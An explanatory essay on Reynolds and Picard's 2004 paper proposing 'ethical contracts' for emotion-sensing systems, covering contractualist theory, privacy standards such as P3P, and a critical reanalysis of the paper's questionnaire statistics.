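# Carson Reynolds and Rosalind Picard on Emotion Sensors, Privacy and Ethical Contracts

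## Emotion sensors and the choices their designers make

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that studies how machines might recognize people's emotions, respond to them, or imitate them. Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab, named the field in her 1997 book *Affective Computing* and founded the lab's Affective Computing Research Group, where Carson Reynolds worked as a graduate student. In their 2004 paper *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, Reynolds and Picard asked whether a computer may ethically sense its user's emotions, and on what terms people would accept this. They proposed that designers state those terms in an "ethical contract" and tried the idea out on volunteers with a web questionnaire.

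The paper fills four pages in the proceedings of CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, which met that April in Vienna. It appeared among the "late breaking results", a category for brief reports of recent and often unfinished work, and Reynolds and Picard called the study a "tentative first step". They had searched the literature and found no earlier study that used ethical theory to evaluate an emotion-sensing system. Things That Think, a Media Lab consortium that Picard co-directed, partly funded the work.

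Reynolds and Picard both built the devices they were worried about. Reynolds wrote a master's thesis on measuring people's frustration with computers. *Designing for Affective Interactions* (Reynolds and Picard, 2001) treated emotion as a kind of feedback that a machine or its designer can use to serve a user better, by learning which of the machine's actions pleased or annoyed that user. Picard later co-founded two companies, Affectiva and Empatica, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rosalind Picard*. Reynolds's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Adversarial uses of affective computing and ethical implications* (2005), was about systems that work against the person they sense.

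### From a squeezed mouse to a recommendation

Reynolds and Picard define an affect sensor as any device that receives a signal and searches it for evidence of emotion. The signal may be a face on video, the melody and stress of speech, a bodily measurement such as skin conductivity, or pressure on a handheld object. Emotional data is anything the sensor records or infers about a person's emotions.

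In one scenario from Reynolds and Picard's questionnaire, a person is at home listening to music through a computer program, and a song excites them. A camera films the listener's face, and pressure sensors on the mouse measure tension in the hand. Software infers excitement from the listener's facial expression and muscle tension. The computer then sends information about the excitement to a recommendation website that categorizes music by the emotions it evokes. Visitors to the site could search for songs that had excited other listeners.

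Inferring emotion is the weakest step, because the mouse measures pressure and a hand can tighten for many reasons. Picard's group had encountered this problem with the TouchPhone, a telephone that used colour to show each speaker how tightly the other was holding the handset. In *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* (2000), Picard describes a call in which a student's colour settled on red when she began asking research questions. She didn't read anything into it, since he could have shifted his grip, but the student then told her that one of the questions had put him under stress. The TouchPhone only transmitted the pressure and left the speakers to discuss what it meant, whereas the system in the music scenario labels the pressure "excitement" and sends that word to a website.

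The group's most impressive accuracy figure at the time was 81 per cent. Picard (2003) explains in *Affective computing* that it came from four sensors on one person's skin, used over several weeks, and an algorithm that had to pick one of eight emotional states. Random guessing would have scored 12.5 per cent, so the signals clearly carried information. But the person was expressing each emotion deliberately, the algorithm never had to consider any emotional state outside those eight, and readings for the same emotion on different days could differ more than readings for different emotions on the same day. Picard warned readers not to conclude that computers could recognize people's emotions with 80 per cent accuracy.

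Emotions have proved no easier to detect from faces. In a 2020 report, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that works on AI policy, pointed to a widely cited review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who saw insurmountable difficulties in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces. Poor accuracy does little to ease the worry about privacy, because the website receives a statement about the listener's feelings whether or not it is true, and a false statement may be worse for the listener.

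### Why the authors thought ethics urgent

Picard had early signs that people would mind. While looking for ways to collect emotional feedback on a large software package at MIT, her group surveyed nine regular users. Five wanted a button for reporting their feelings, and the other four wanted something to hit or squeeze. Only one chose a microphone that would detect stress in the voice. Nine people are too few to generalize from, but none of them chose video, the kind of sensing the 2004 scenario relies on. Picard took the result as a reason for restraint, and wrote that the group's ethic "insists on giving users choices and control".

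Picard had been collecting objections for some years by then. Her 1997 book has a chapter called "Potential Concerns". The bookseller TextbookRush reproduces its section headings, one of which directly addresses the computer designer. They include human privacy, lie detection, "Centralized Recognition and Control" and the question "Who or What is Responsible?"

Manipulation was another worry, and Picard's own group had produced evidence for it. Seventy people test-played a dull computer game, about half of them with simulated network delays that kept freezing it. Each player then went through one of three text dialogues, which ignored the player's feelings, invited the player to vent them, or offered sympathy and, in extreme cases, an apology. Everyone then had to return to the game, and those who had received sympathy played significantly longer than the others, even though the software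 had fixed nothing. Picard found this both encouraging and disturbing, since a company could rush out a faulty product and soothe its customers instead of repairing it, though she doubted that this would work repeatedly on the same person. Two years later, in *Computers that recognise and respond to user emotion*, Picard and Klein (2002) defended deliberately recognising emotion as a way to help users meet their own needs, and discussed objections to it.

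Eva Hudlicka, playing devil's advocate, wrote a set of criticisms for Picard to answer. The bluntest was that emotions are ultimately private, so any attempt by a machine to detect them is the ultimate breach of ethics, and users will never accept it. Picard replied that if your boss yells at you so that you will notice the anger, it is surely not wrong to notice it, or to try to calm your boss by sharing some new information. She conceded that the question gets harder if you detect the anger secretly and mean to exploit it. She also accepted that machines might be used unscrupulously to mislead customers, violate norms of privacy, or calm an emotion that was doing some good.

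The reply defeats the claim that reading people's emotions is always wrong, because people read one another's feelings all day and mostly do no harm. It is weaker in the case of the listener at home, who smiles at a song without addressing anyone. Picard grants that secrecy and purpose affect whether sensing is acceptable, so the dispute is about the conditions that make it acceptable, which are the subject of the 2004 paper.

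Reynolds and Picard cite a call for research proposals from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, for an "Integrated System for Emotional State Recognition". The call's full title names two purposes, enhancing human performance and detecting criminal intent. Reynolds and Picard say the call emphasized technologies that could work without the consent or knowledge of the people sensed. The firm Genex Technologies had a similar aim in its proposal to the US Navy, *A Novel Integrated Deception Recognition System Using Thermal and 3D/2D Imaging Analysis* (2004), which described a thermal camera that would detect "concealed intent" from images of the face and head. The firm hoped for a remotely operated sensor and named airport security among the uses. It also expected to sell the technology for monitoring drivers' alertness, a use that could have benefited the people being monitored.

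Reynolds and Picard borrowed a term from the philosopher James Moor to describe the lack of rules in this area. As they summarize it, Moor's 1985 article "What is Computer Ethics?" described the subject as dealing with the "policy vacuums" and "conceptual muddles" that information technology brings about. A policy vacuum opens when a technology lets people do something for which there is no settled rule, and a conceptual muddle makes the rule hard to write. Emotional data involve both. It is unclear in what sense a smile is private when anyone in the room can see it, but guests at a party don't keep a dated record of every smile and the song that caused it, as a sensor could.

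Reynolds and Picard held that affect sensors had opened such a vacuum. They called the ethical consequences "unstudied" and said designers had no method for dealing with them that users would accept. "Unstudied" is a little strong, given how much Picard had already written, but it is fair if it means that nobody had systematically asked users about the consequences. The vacuum was mostly outside the laboratory. MIT Media Lab's *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments*, in its current form, requires an MIT committee to approve every experiment on people and allows participants to withdraw and have their data deleted. It cites the US federal regulations on informed consent, but those apply to research on human subjects and would not cover a company that sold the same camera and mouse with a music player.

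### Decisions inside the device

Reynolds and Picard's central claim about technology is that a system reflects its designer's ethical decisions. They argue that computers as currently built have no free will, so they cannot choose between good and bad and largely carry out their designers' choices. For an affect sensor, the most important choices are which emotions it recognizes, who can see the results, and how they are used. They imagine a system that detects fear with electrodes and video cameras and gives the data to anyone who asks, and speculate that its users would feel their privacy invaded. A different rule about access might change that reaction even if the sensors stayed the same.

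The group's pressure-sensitive mouse is a better example than the imaginary fear detector. The version Picard described in 2000, part of Reynolds's work on an interface that would adapt to its user, contained foam that could distinguish gentle handling from pounding. It sensed pressure only when the user pointed at a feedback icon, so a person who never did so disclosed nothing. The music scenario of 2004 mentions no such icon, and the mouse supplies evidence of excitement while the person is simply listening. The two cases use much the same hardware but differ in whether the user has to do something before sensing begins, which the designer decides in advance.

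As support, Reynolds and Picard cite interviews with computer-science students that Batya Friedman, a researcher on human values in computing, published in 1995. Of the students, 75 per cent attributed "decision-making" to computers, but only 21 per cent held the computer "morally responsible" for errors. One student explained that a computer's decisions are ones "that somebody else made before and programmed into the computer". Friedman concluded that designers should make clear through the system itself that a human is responsible for the consequences of its use. Reynolds and Picard go further and ask designers to disclose their moral decisions.

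The interviews support less than Reynolds and Picard need. They record what students believed about computers, and a belief that programs contain their authors' decisions does not show that they do. The two percentages also do not show whom students held responsible if not the computer. They may have blamed the programmer, the person at the keyboard, or nobody. The student's remark states the thesis exactly, but it comes from one person in a group that learns early that programs do what somebody wrote. People who have never written a program might answer differently. The interviews were also about errors, whereas a sensor that sends a listener's excitement to a website is working as intended.

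Part of the claim hardly needs interviews to support it, because designers determine where a device sends its data even if they give the matter no thought. The more debatable part is that users experience these decisions and can judge them. A listener can see the camera and feel the mouse, but can't tell from either who reads the record afterwards or whether the website will use it for something else next year.

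The designer also does not make every important decision. Reynolds notes in the abstract of the 2005 thesis that people use many technologies in situations their designers did not anticipate and would not have intended. An employer or police force that buys an affect sensor makes its own choices about access and purpose, which may undo the designer's. The claim therefore holds best when one party both builds and runs the system, as the website in the music scenario might.

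Reynolds and Picard took a different approach to the same problem in a companion paper on displays that adapt to a user's emotions. They start from value-sensitive design, developed by Friedman and others, in which designers identify the human values that a system affects and consider them throughout the work. They name calmness, autonomy and informed consent, and propose experiments to learn how adaptive technologies affect these values. The three could conflict. For example, a screen that dimmed whenever its user seemed agitated might make the room calmer, but it would be acting on a feeling the user had not chosen to report, and possibly against the user's wishes.

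The MIT Media Lab policy lists the same values, plus privacy, as the near-term concerns of affective computing. Its pledged practical measures include encryption, separating a person's identity from the emotional data, and communication protocols that require informed consent. Each is a design decision of the kind the 2004 paper describes, and a user would have trouble detecting any of them. Value-sensitive design gives the designer a list of things to protect, but a user deciding whether to switch the sensor on also needs to know what the designer decided.

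## The ethical contract between designer and user

Users often can't see what the designer of an affect sensor decided, so Reynolds and Picard propose that the designer write it down. They call the theory behind this proposal design contractualism. According to the theory, an interactive technology involves a contract between its designer and its user, even if nobody has put it into words.

### From a designer's decisions to a duty to explain them

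Reynolds and Picard begin with the ethical decisions that a designer builds into a device. Someone who first encounters the device is in what they call an "initial bargaining position" and decides whether to use it by judging the ethical stance they find in it. Reynolds and Picard then draw on the idea from moral philosophy that respect for people requires moral principles we can justify to each person. They conclude that designers should make their moral decisions public and try to justify them to every user.

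Reynolds and Picard left open whether computers might one day give rise to new kinds of ethics. For the time being, they treated computer ethics as a "microethics", like medical or environmental ethics, which applies a general moral theory to one field. Their general theory is contractualism, the source of the principle about justification to each person.

A contract can be implicit, and the user then discovers the designer's decisions by using the device for a while. Reynolds and Picard suggest that the user's comfort could indicate how well those decisions match the user's expectations. But people can only be uncomfortable about what they notice, so listeners might stay comfortable for years while a music website secretly sold its records of their excitement.

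An explicit contract is a written statement that a user can judge before trying the product. Reynolds and Picard gave the example of a person who accepts open-source software because its makers adhere to a particular contract, and rejects a closed-source alternative, sometimes without using either. They took the spread of website privacy policies as evidence that explicit design contractualism was already happening, and also cited P3P and the Debian social contract as examples.

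The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, developed the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) to spare people from having to read privacy policies. In *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.0 (P3P1.0) Specification*, Cranor, Langheinrich and colleagues (2000) imagine a shopper called Sheila whose browser fetches a coded version of each page's privacy policy and compares it with preferences she has set. If she has asked for a warning whenever a site wants her telephone number, one appears at the checkout and she can cancel the order. She could also ask for a warning only if the shop would pass the number on or use it for something besides her order. P3P could not technically force a site to follow its policy, and Cranor and colleagues left enforcement to the law and to self-regulation.

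The Debian social contract is a set of promises by the people who make a free operating system. Debian (1997) undertook to keep the system entirely free software, to put the interests of users and the free-software community first, and to leave its whole database of reported faults open to the public. The developers refined the text in a month-long email conference. Anyone who wants to join them has to show support for its principles, according to the Debian Handbook, and amending it takes a three-quarters majority. (They ratified a second version on 26 April 2004, while CHI was meeting in Vienna.)

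Debian users don't sign or promise anything, so the agreement is really among the developers. Users can still check on them, because anyone can read the source code and bug reports. A promise about who sees emotional data is much harder to check, because any misuse would happen on someone else's server.

### Bargaining and justification

Reynolds and Picard borrow from two moral theories based on agreement, contractarianism and contractualism. They quote Ann Cudd's entry "Contractarianism" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which traces the first theory to Thomas Hobbes and the second to Immanuel Kant. In contractarianism, self-interested people accept moral rules because each of them is better off with them. In contractualism, people owe one another respect as rational beings, and therefore owe one another a justification.

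The passage Reynolds and Picard quote defines the Kantian view, but the phrase "initial bargaining position" comes from David Gauthier, the best-known modern Hobbesian. Cudd's entry deals mostly with the Hobbesian side, which may explain how the phrase came to be in the paper. In *Ethical issues in affective computing*, Cowie draws a similar contrast for researchers in the field between Hobbes, who thought a strong authority could and should impose the moral contract, and others, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who think it should emerge from shared values.

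The difference matters most when the parties are unequal. What people can get from a bargain depends on what happens to them if they reach no agreement. A listener who would lose only song recommendations can hold out for good terms, but a student whose school requires the same sensor will accept nearly any terms. John Rawls described the outcome of such a bargain as "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier saw this danger and required that nobody reach their starting position by making others worse off. Reynolds and Picard set no such condition on users' starting positions.

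According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon's test is that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on how heavily it burdens them compared with how heavily the alternatives would burden other people, not on how well anyone can bargain.

In the music scenario, listeners could press a button when a song is exciting instead of being watched by a camera. The website would still get its label, and nobody would have a camera running at home. The drawback for everyone else is that some listeners would forget to press the button. So a listener could reasonably reject the camera even if thousands of others had clicked "accept", because Scanlon does not let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's more serious complaint. The designer might answer that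 people are poor judges of their own excitement, which would at least be an attempt to justify the camera, unlike counting satisfied users.

For Scanlon, whether people can complain about terms they accepted depends on whether they had a worthwhile opportunity to avoid the burden, and whether others did enough to provide that opportunity. He rejects what the encyclopedia calls the Forfeiture View, that people who accept the terms have given up their right to complain. A click on "accept" is therefore weak evidence that the terms are justifiable, particularly if the person knew little or had no good alternative. Refusal is also weak evidence that the terms are unjustifiable, since someone may turn down fair terms.

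Reynolds and Picard's argument has another gap, because contractualism alone doesn't establish that designers must disclose anything. It requires that a decision be justifiable, and a decision can be justifiable even if the designer never announces it. For example, a sensor that erased every reading within a second might give nobody grounds for complaint, even without a written statement.

Contractualists discuss a case called Hazardous Waste that suggests an answer. City officials have to remove dangerous chemicals, and can either warn the public or do the work in secret. Suppose a warning would attract a few reckless sightseers, so that more people would be hurt than if the officials kept quiet. Contractualists still say the officials should give the warning, because everyone has reason to object when officials hide important information on the ground that the public can't handle it. People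 have the same reason to object to a designer who secretly senses their emotions for their own good. This argument supports disclosure better than anything in the 2004 paper, but it applies only to information that people have good reason to want.

### The contract that participants read

After an introduction, the terms of the contract in the questionnaire took up three sentences, or about fifty words. The version for the music scenario limited access, purpose and identification, and described the method of sensing.

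The emotional data "can only be accessed by users of the website". If anyone can join the website, then anyone can see the data, so this restriction protects the listener less than it appears to. Taken literally, it also excludes the website's own staff, who could hardly run the service without access to the data.

The clause that states the purpose is the strongest of the four. It allows the website to use the recorded excitement only "to recommend content to members of this website", which rules out selling it to an advertiser or passing it to an employer. The members include people other than the listener, so the website may use one person's excitement to recommend music to a stranger.

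The contract also describes the data as anonymous but doesn't explain how. In the scenario, the website offers features based on preferences the listener has set, so it presumably keeps some sort of account for each person. The contract doesn't rule out linking that account to the data about the listener's excitement.

The contract describes the sensing method only by repeating the scenario's sentence about the camera and the mouse, which participants without a contract also read. It does not state how often the system is wrong or whether the video ever leaves the house.

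Another sentence asks participants to imagine using the system for a month and finding that it behaves "just as the contract dictates". This assures them that the website keeps its word rather than adding a term to the contract, and it combines the explicit contract with the trial period that Reynolds and Picard associate with implicit ones. A month of real use could not give a listener this much assurance.

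P3P had a fuller list of things to disclose than the 2004 contract. Herman (2002), in *The P3P Vocabulary*, reduced this list to nine questions, which the contract only partly answers.

| Question in P3P | Answer in the 2004 contract |
|---|---|
| Who collects the data? | The recommendation website |
| What data? | Excitement, inferred from video and mouse pressure |
| For what purpose? | Recommending content to members |
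| Can the person opt in or out of particular uses? | No answer |
| Who else receives the data? | Users of the website |
| What access does the collector provide to the information it holds? | Nothing beyond the clause on users |
| How long does the collector keep it? | No answer |
| How are disputes resolved? | No answer |
| Where is the human-readable policy? | The contract is itself readable |

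The full P3P specification also had a field for remedies, where a site stated what it would do if it broke its policy. The 2004 contract offers no remedies, and it does not let the listener withdraw, have old data deleted, or object if the website changes the terms. The listener never agrees to the contract either. When the scenario begins, the computer has already detected the excitement and is sending it off. Reynolds and Picard had good reason to leave things out of a short questionnaire text, but a company that copied it would promise very little.

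A more serious omission is that the contract gives no reasons. In their theory, Reynolds and Picard want designers to justify their decisions as well as disclose them, but participants were not told why the website needs a camera or why other members should have access.

It's also unclear who makes this contract with the user. In the theory it is the designer, but in the questionnaire it is the website. Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, separates the developer, who builds an emotion-recognition system and is responsible for whether it works, from the operator, who deploys it and is responsible for how it treats the data. Under that division, the developer is responsible for the clause about method, and the operator for those about access and purpose. A developer that sells its sensor to a website can't honestly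 promise how the website will behave unless it keeps some control over it.

The ethical contract is hard to classify, but it most resembles a privacy notice, which an organization publishes and nobody has to accept. A legal contract needs the agreement of both sides, which the 2004 text does not record, and a court can order a remedy when one side breaks it.

People give informed consent when they know what will happen, are free to refuse, and agree. Cowie notes that experiments in affective computing have followed codes written for psychologists, and the American Psychological Association's code has a separate heading for consent to recording voices and images. A contract like the one in the questionnaire could give listeners the information they need, but they would still have to consent.

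### Refusal, unread terms and bystanders

The user can do little real bargaining. The listener can't remove the clause that gives other members access, or agree to the mouse but not the camera. Reynolds and Picard could reply that a listener who refuses loses little, because they can still play music, and that a website that loses enough people will have to improve its terms. They could add that the duty to justify the terms applies however little power the user has. This is a fair defence of a music website, but an employee whose manager has installed the sensor may have to choose between accepting it and losing the job.

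Many people will also never read the terms. P3P could have helped, since the browser read them instead, but its history is discouraging. Internet Explorer accepted third-party cookies (small files that let a site recognize a returning visitor) only if they came with a valid P3P code. According to http.dev's *P3P*, a reference page for web developers, many sites sent minimal or made-up codes just to get their cookies accepted. Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006) report in *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* that the group maintaining P3P had lost the support it needed from software makers. The W3C retired that document in 2018.

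A better reply for Reynolds and Picard is that a published promise can protect people who never read it, because a journalist or a regulator can read it and catch the company breaking it. This works only if the promise is specific enough to break and someone outside the company can find out what happens to the data.

An emotion sensor may also read people who were never shown a contract. If a friend is sitting next to the listener, the camera may film the friend's face as well. Ong points out that the person whose emotions a system reads may not know that the system or its operator exists. Reynolds and Picard conclude that designers should justify their decisions to each user, which leaves out the friend. The principle they took from Cudd covers each person, so they would do best to follow it and extend this duty to everyone the sensor reads.

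That would make the designer's task harder. Contractualists discuss a similar case, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel but lives under a flight path that nobody asked him about. One answer is that he, like everyone, gains from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals, even if this exposes others to small risks. The same answer is less convincing for the listener's friend, because the designer could make the software ignore every face but the listener's, whereas an aeroplane has to fly over somebody.

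### From disclosure to design

Jeremy Pitt of Imperial College London took up the term in an article for engineers, *Design Contractualism for Pervasive/Affective Computing* (2012). It concerns surroundings full of sensors, where clothes, bodies and rooms continuously supply signals that software can turn into estimates of emotion. Pitt saw overwhelming evidence that people will trade such data for services and social benefits, and equally strong evidence that some providers will appropriate, combine and mine it. If he is right about both, people's willingness to trade is weak evidence that the terms are fair.

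By 2014 design contractualism had become more demanding. Designers were now supposed to work out what is morally, legally and socially right and build it into the system, much as a default setting can protect privacy without anyone having to choose it. One example was a game about electricity supply in which the power cuts out if all the players switch on their appliances at once, so they have to coordinate. Another project gave people in a shared workplace an interface for organizing their own rules, which is closer to a real agreement than the text in the 2004 questionnaire.

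This change helps people whom disclosure doesn't protect. A sensor that deletes its video immediately protects the friend in the room and the user who skips the terms. But the change also requires users to put more trust in the designer, who may judge badly, and without a public statement they can't know what the designer decided or why. A designer can build in protections and also explain them publicly, and Reynolds and Picard's own principle seems to require both.

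The MIT Media Lab group's policy on affective computing, which cites the 2004 paper, draws on each approach. Its rules on withdrawal and deletion give experiment participants the rights that the questionnaire's contract left out. Participants also have "absolute authority" over the release of anything that would breach their anonymity, and can ask what an experiment may reveal about them.

The group's pledges for the systems it develops are looser. They combine consent with built-in protections, such as real-time algorithms that store no sensitive information. The group promises to use "any reasonable means", which leaves it to judge what is reasonable, and the pledge gives users of the finished systems no right to withdraw or to have their data deleted.

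## What the 2004 experiment found

Reynolds and Picard expected that an ethical contract would make an affect sensor more acceptable to its users. To measure ethical acceptability, they asked people whether they thought the system respected their privacy, how comfortable they would feel with it, and whether they would use it. They also asked how certain people were of their answers.

### Two pilots and a web questionnaire

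Reynolds and Picard ran two pilots. The first was a paper questionnaire for visitors to the laboratory. Its results supported the hypothesis, but the visitors were not a random sample and much of the data was incomplete. The second pilot, run on the web, corrected those problems but did not balance participants properly across the conditions. They give no figures from either pilot.

For the main study, Reynolds and Picard sent invitations to departmental email lists and posted them on community websites. They asked for about 15 minutes to answer questions on scenarios "motivated by recent research developments" and offered no payment. They randomly assigned each person either to read a contract with every scenario or to a control group that saw no contracts. Everyone read four scenarios in random order, one each for joy, anger, sadness and excitement. Each scenario involved a website that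 recommended either music or news. Everyone answered the same questions on seven-point scales.

Random assignment is the main strength of this design. The two groups should differ only by chance in age, temperament or dislike of cameras, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the contract text.

Reynolds and Picard do not explain how they paired emotions with websites in the scenarios. If joy always appeared with a music website, for example, nobody could separate the effect of the emotion from that of the website. They also introduce their sample scenario as the one about joy, but its text mentions only excitement. If the questionnaire had the same mistake, some participants read about excitement twice and never about joy. Neither problem affects the comparison between people with and without a contract, since both groups read the same scenarios.

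The questionnaire drew 125 responses, of which 64 were complete and free of errors, 33 from people without a contract and 31 from people with one. These 34 men and 30 women had an average age of 30. They reported 12 nationalities, and 71 per cent were from the United States. They were highly educated, with 56 per cent reporting postgraduate education, 39 per cent undergraduate and 5 per cent secondary, so they may find it easier than most people to read and weigh a set of terms.

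### The ratings

Participants rated how using such a system would affect their privacy, from 1 ("completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"). The average rating was 2.6 without a contract and 3.4 with one. The midpoint is 4, so even participants who had read a contract leaned towards "invaded" on average. Reynolds and Picard call 3.4 "more neutral", though still far from complete respect.

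To test whether chance could explain the gap, Reynolds and Picard used an analysis of variance, which compares the difference between the groups' averages with the spread of answers inside each group. This gives a number called F, which is usually near 1 if the groups differ only by chance. Here F was 14.57, with a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that if the contract had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up in about two of every 10,000 experiments.

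Analysis of variance assumes that the answers follow a bell-shaped curve, which ratings limited to seven whole numbers can only approximate. Reynolds and Picard therefore added the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers from lowest to highest and checks whether one group tends to rank above the other. It gave a chi-squared of 12.37 and a p-value of 0.0004, so the result doesn't depend on assuming a bell-shaped curve.

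Because a p-value does not measure the size of an effect, Reynolds and Picard also report Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary). Here d was 0.48, a medium effect by the usual conventions. The difference before rounding was 0.73 points, so the standard deviation must have been about 1.5 points. They also express the effect as a correlation of 0.23, which means that whether there was a contract accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

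The other questions gave weaker results. Comfort was somewhat higher with a contract, but the p-value of 0.08 was above the customary threshold of 0.05. Willingness to use the system and certainty did not differ significantly, and the paper gives no averages for them.

The contract led participants to judge the technology as more respectful of privacy, but it did not make them measurably more willing to use it. This does not fit well with design contractualism, which holds that people accept or reject a technology by judging the ethical decisions in it. Perhaps the participants had no use for a website that had information about their moods. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on willingness.

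### Sixty-four people or 256 answers

Both tests assume that every observation is independent. But each person rated privacy four times, and someone who hates the idea of a camera at home will probably give four low ratings. Those four ratings carry less information than single ratings from four different people.

Reynolds and Picard do not state whether they allowed for this. Their published figures suggest that they did not, and that they treated the 64 people's answers as 256 independent observations. This is an inference from arithmetic, which the raw data could overturn. It uses a standard formula for two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂:

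F = d² × n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

A d of 0.48 with 132 answers from the control group and 124 from the contract group gives an F of about 14.7, close to the published 14.57. The same d with 33 and 31 people gives an F of only about 3.7 and a p-value of about 0.06.

Two other figures also fit 256 observations rather than 64. An F of 14.57 gives a p-value of 0.0002 with 256 observations and 0.0003 with 64. For the Kruskal-Wallis test, dividing chi-squared by one less than the number of observations gives the share of the variation in ranks that the contract accounts for. That share is 5 per cent with 256 answers, the same as the published correlation implies, and would be 20 per cent with 64 people. The paper prints only the first of the two "degrees of freedom" that normally accompany an F statistic. The second would have shown how many observations the test used.

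A rough correction is to divide the published F by 1 + 3r, where r is the correlation between one person's answers. When r is 0, a person's four answers are as informative as answers from four people, and F doesn't change. When r is 1, each person has given the same answer four times, and F falls to a quarter of its published value. The same division works approximately for the Kruskal-Wallis chi-squared.

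| Correlation r | Corrected F | p-value | Corrected chi-squared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 0.0003 | 12.4 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.02 | 4.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.67 | 4.8 | 0.03 | 4.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.04 | 3.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.88 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 3.4 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.06 | 3.1 | 0.08 |

The p-values for F in the table assume 64 people, which is why the top one is 0.0003.

The 2004 paper doesn't report the within-person correlation, r, but a much larger survey gives an idea of its size. Roemmich (2025), in *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI*, asked 685 people how comfortable they would be with employers and healthcare providers inferring their emotions in many scenarios. The within-person correlation was 0.72 in a nationally representative US sample and 0.67 in a second sample of people from minority groups. The comparison is imperfect because Roemmich's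 ratings measured comfort rather than privacy. The 2004 scenarios also resembled one another more than Roemmich's did, which might make r higher in the 2004 experiment.

At values like these, the effect on privacy ratings remains only just significant by the usual standard. The p-value from the F test stays below 0.05 until r reaches about 0.88, and the p-value from the Kruskal-Wallis test does so until about 0.74. If r is 0.7, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the contract's effect runs from less than a tenth of a point to about 1.4 points, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the published one. The evidence for a gain in comfort largely disappears, with a p-value of about 0.3.

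The study also looked for three signs of ethical acceptability and found one. A strict correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, which the privacy result would probably not meet. The experiment is still some evidence that the contract text raised privacy ratings, but much weaker evidence than the p-value of 0.0002 suggests.

### What else the contract changed

Even if the effect is real, it's hard to tell which part of the contract caused it, because people read about the limits on use and access, the anonymity and the month of kept promises all at once. They also saw the word "contract", which may be reassuring in itself.

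The description of the sensors, which the control group had also read, probably had little effect. Nearly everything else the contract told people was good news.

The month of good behaviour is the most troublesome addition because the control group had no comparable month with the system. The contract group may have been responding to the website's record. A friend's assurance that the site had never misused anything might have worked just as well without a contract.

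Reynolds and Picard tested only favourable terms. A contract stating that the website sells data about each listener's moods to advertisers would also be full disclosure, but participants would presumably rate their privacy lower than if they had read nothing. Without such a contract, the study can't separate the effect of being told the terms from the effect of the terms themselves. Control participants had to guess who would see the data, and some may have guessed something worse than the contract allowed.

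Nobody in either group could agree or refuse, so the ratings don't show whether asking permission makes people feel more respected.

A simpler explanation is also possible. Participants read that their data was anonymous and restricted before they answered a question about their privacy, so some of the 0.73 points may show only that they had understood the text.

### The missing half

In the main study, 61 of the 125 responses, almost half, were unusable. Incomplete data had been one of the reasons for abandoning the first pilot. By comparison, Roemmich discarded 76 submissions, about a tenth, and kept 685, though that survey paid its participants.

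Losing responses makes any study less precise, but in an experiment it can also undo the random assignment. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that people often quit online experiments, and that who quits can depend on the condition they are in. In one of their demonstrations, described in Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, 36 per cent of the people who had to write a defence of their views on gun control dropped out, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody left the group with nothing to write. As a result, writing the defence seemed to make people more supportive of restrictions.

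The contract group in 2004 had four extra passages to read. The numbers who finished, 31 and 33, suggest that the contracts did not drive many more people away, but the kinds of people who finished may have differed between the groups. Suspicious readers might have given up on the contracts while equally suspicious people in the control group carried on. For example, if half of each group dropped out and the missing contract readers would have averaged 2.6, the same as everyone without a contract, the true difference would be about 0.37 points, half of what the study found. Readers can't check this because Reynolds and Picard don't report how the 61 divided between the conditions or what counted as an error.

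Reynolds and Picard did worry about the opposite problem, people responding more than once, but thought it unlikely because the task was boring and unpaid. This is plausible, but boredom could also make people quit halfway.

### Opinions about an imaginary system

Reynolds and Picard admitted that questionnaires have "many shortcomings", including that people may not behave as they predict. But they pointed out that a web questionnaire can quickly present many situations to many people at their own computers. It also avoids missed appointments and the influence of an experimenter in the room. Their best argument was that entering into a contract is a conscious act, so conscious opinions are a reasonable place to start.

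That is a fair defence for a first study. The scenarios also usefully told everyone how the computer would infer emotion from a person's face and grip. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, a manuscript about the same survey as the dissertation, Roemmich and Andalibi argue that people may underestimate the risks of emotion sensing, and that studies capture their concerns better when they explain how the data is processed.

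The defence applies less well to real products. Participants saw the terms in the questionnaire before giving their judgment, so the results estimate how a contract affects people who read it. The effect across all users would be smaller if many skip the terms.

The paper's conclusion that participants "displayed a significant preference for ethical contracts" also goes further than its data. One group gave higher privacy ratings than another, but no participant saw the same system both with and without a contract, so the ratings don't show a preference between the two. The question closest to a choice was whether participants would use the system, and the contract made no significant difference to their answers.

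Reynolds and Picard also claim that the contract made a significant difference for both music and news, and that it helped regardless of which emotion the computer detected. They report no separate averages or tests for any of these cases, so readers can't judge how consistent the effect was.

Reynolds and Picard wanted to know how the results would change with real sensors, and Reynolds (2005) later ran experiments with working ones. They also suggested asking users what they regard as signs of ethical interaction, since privacy is probably only one of several things that matter to users.

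### A design that could separate the ingredients

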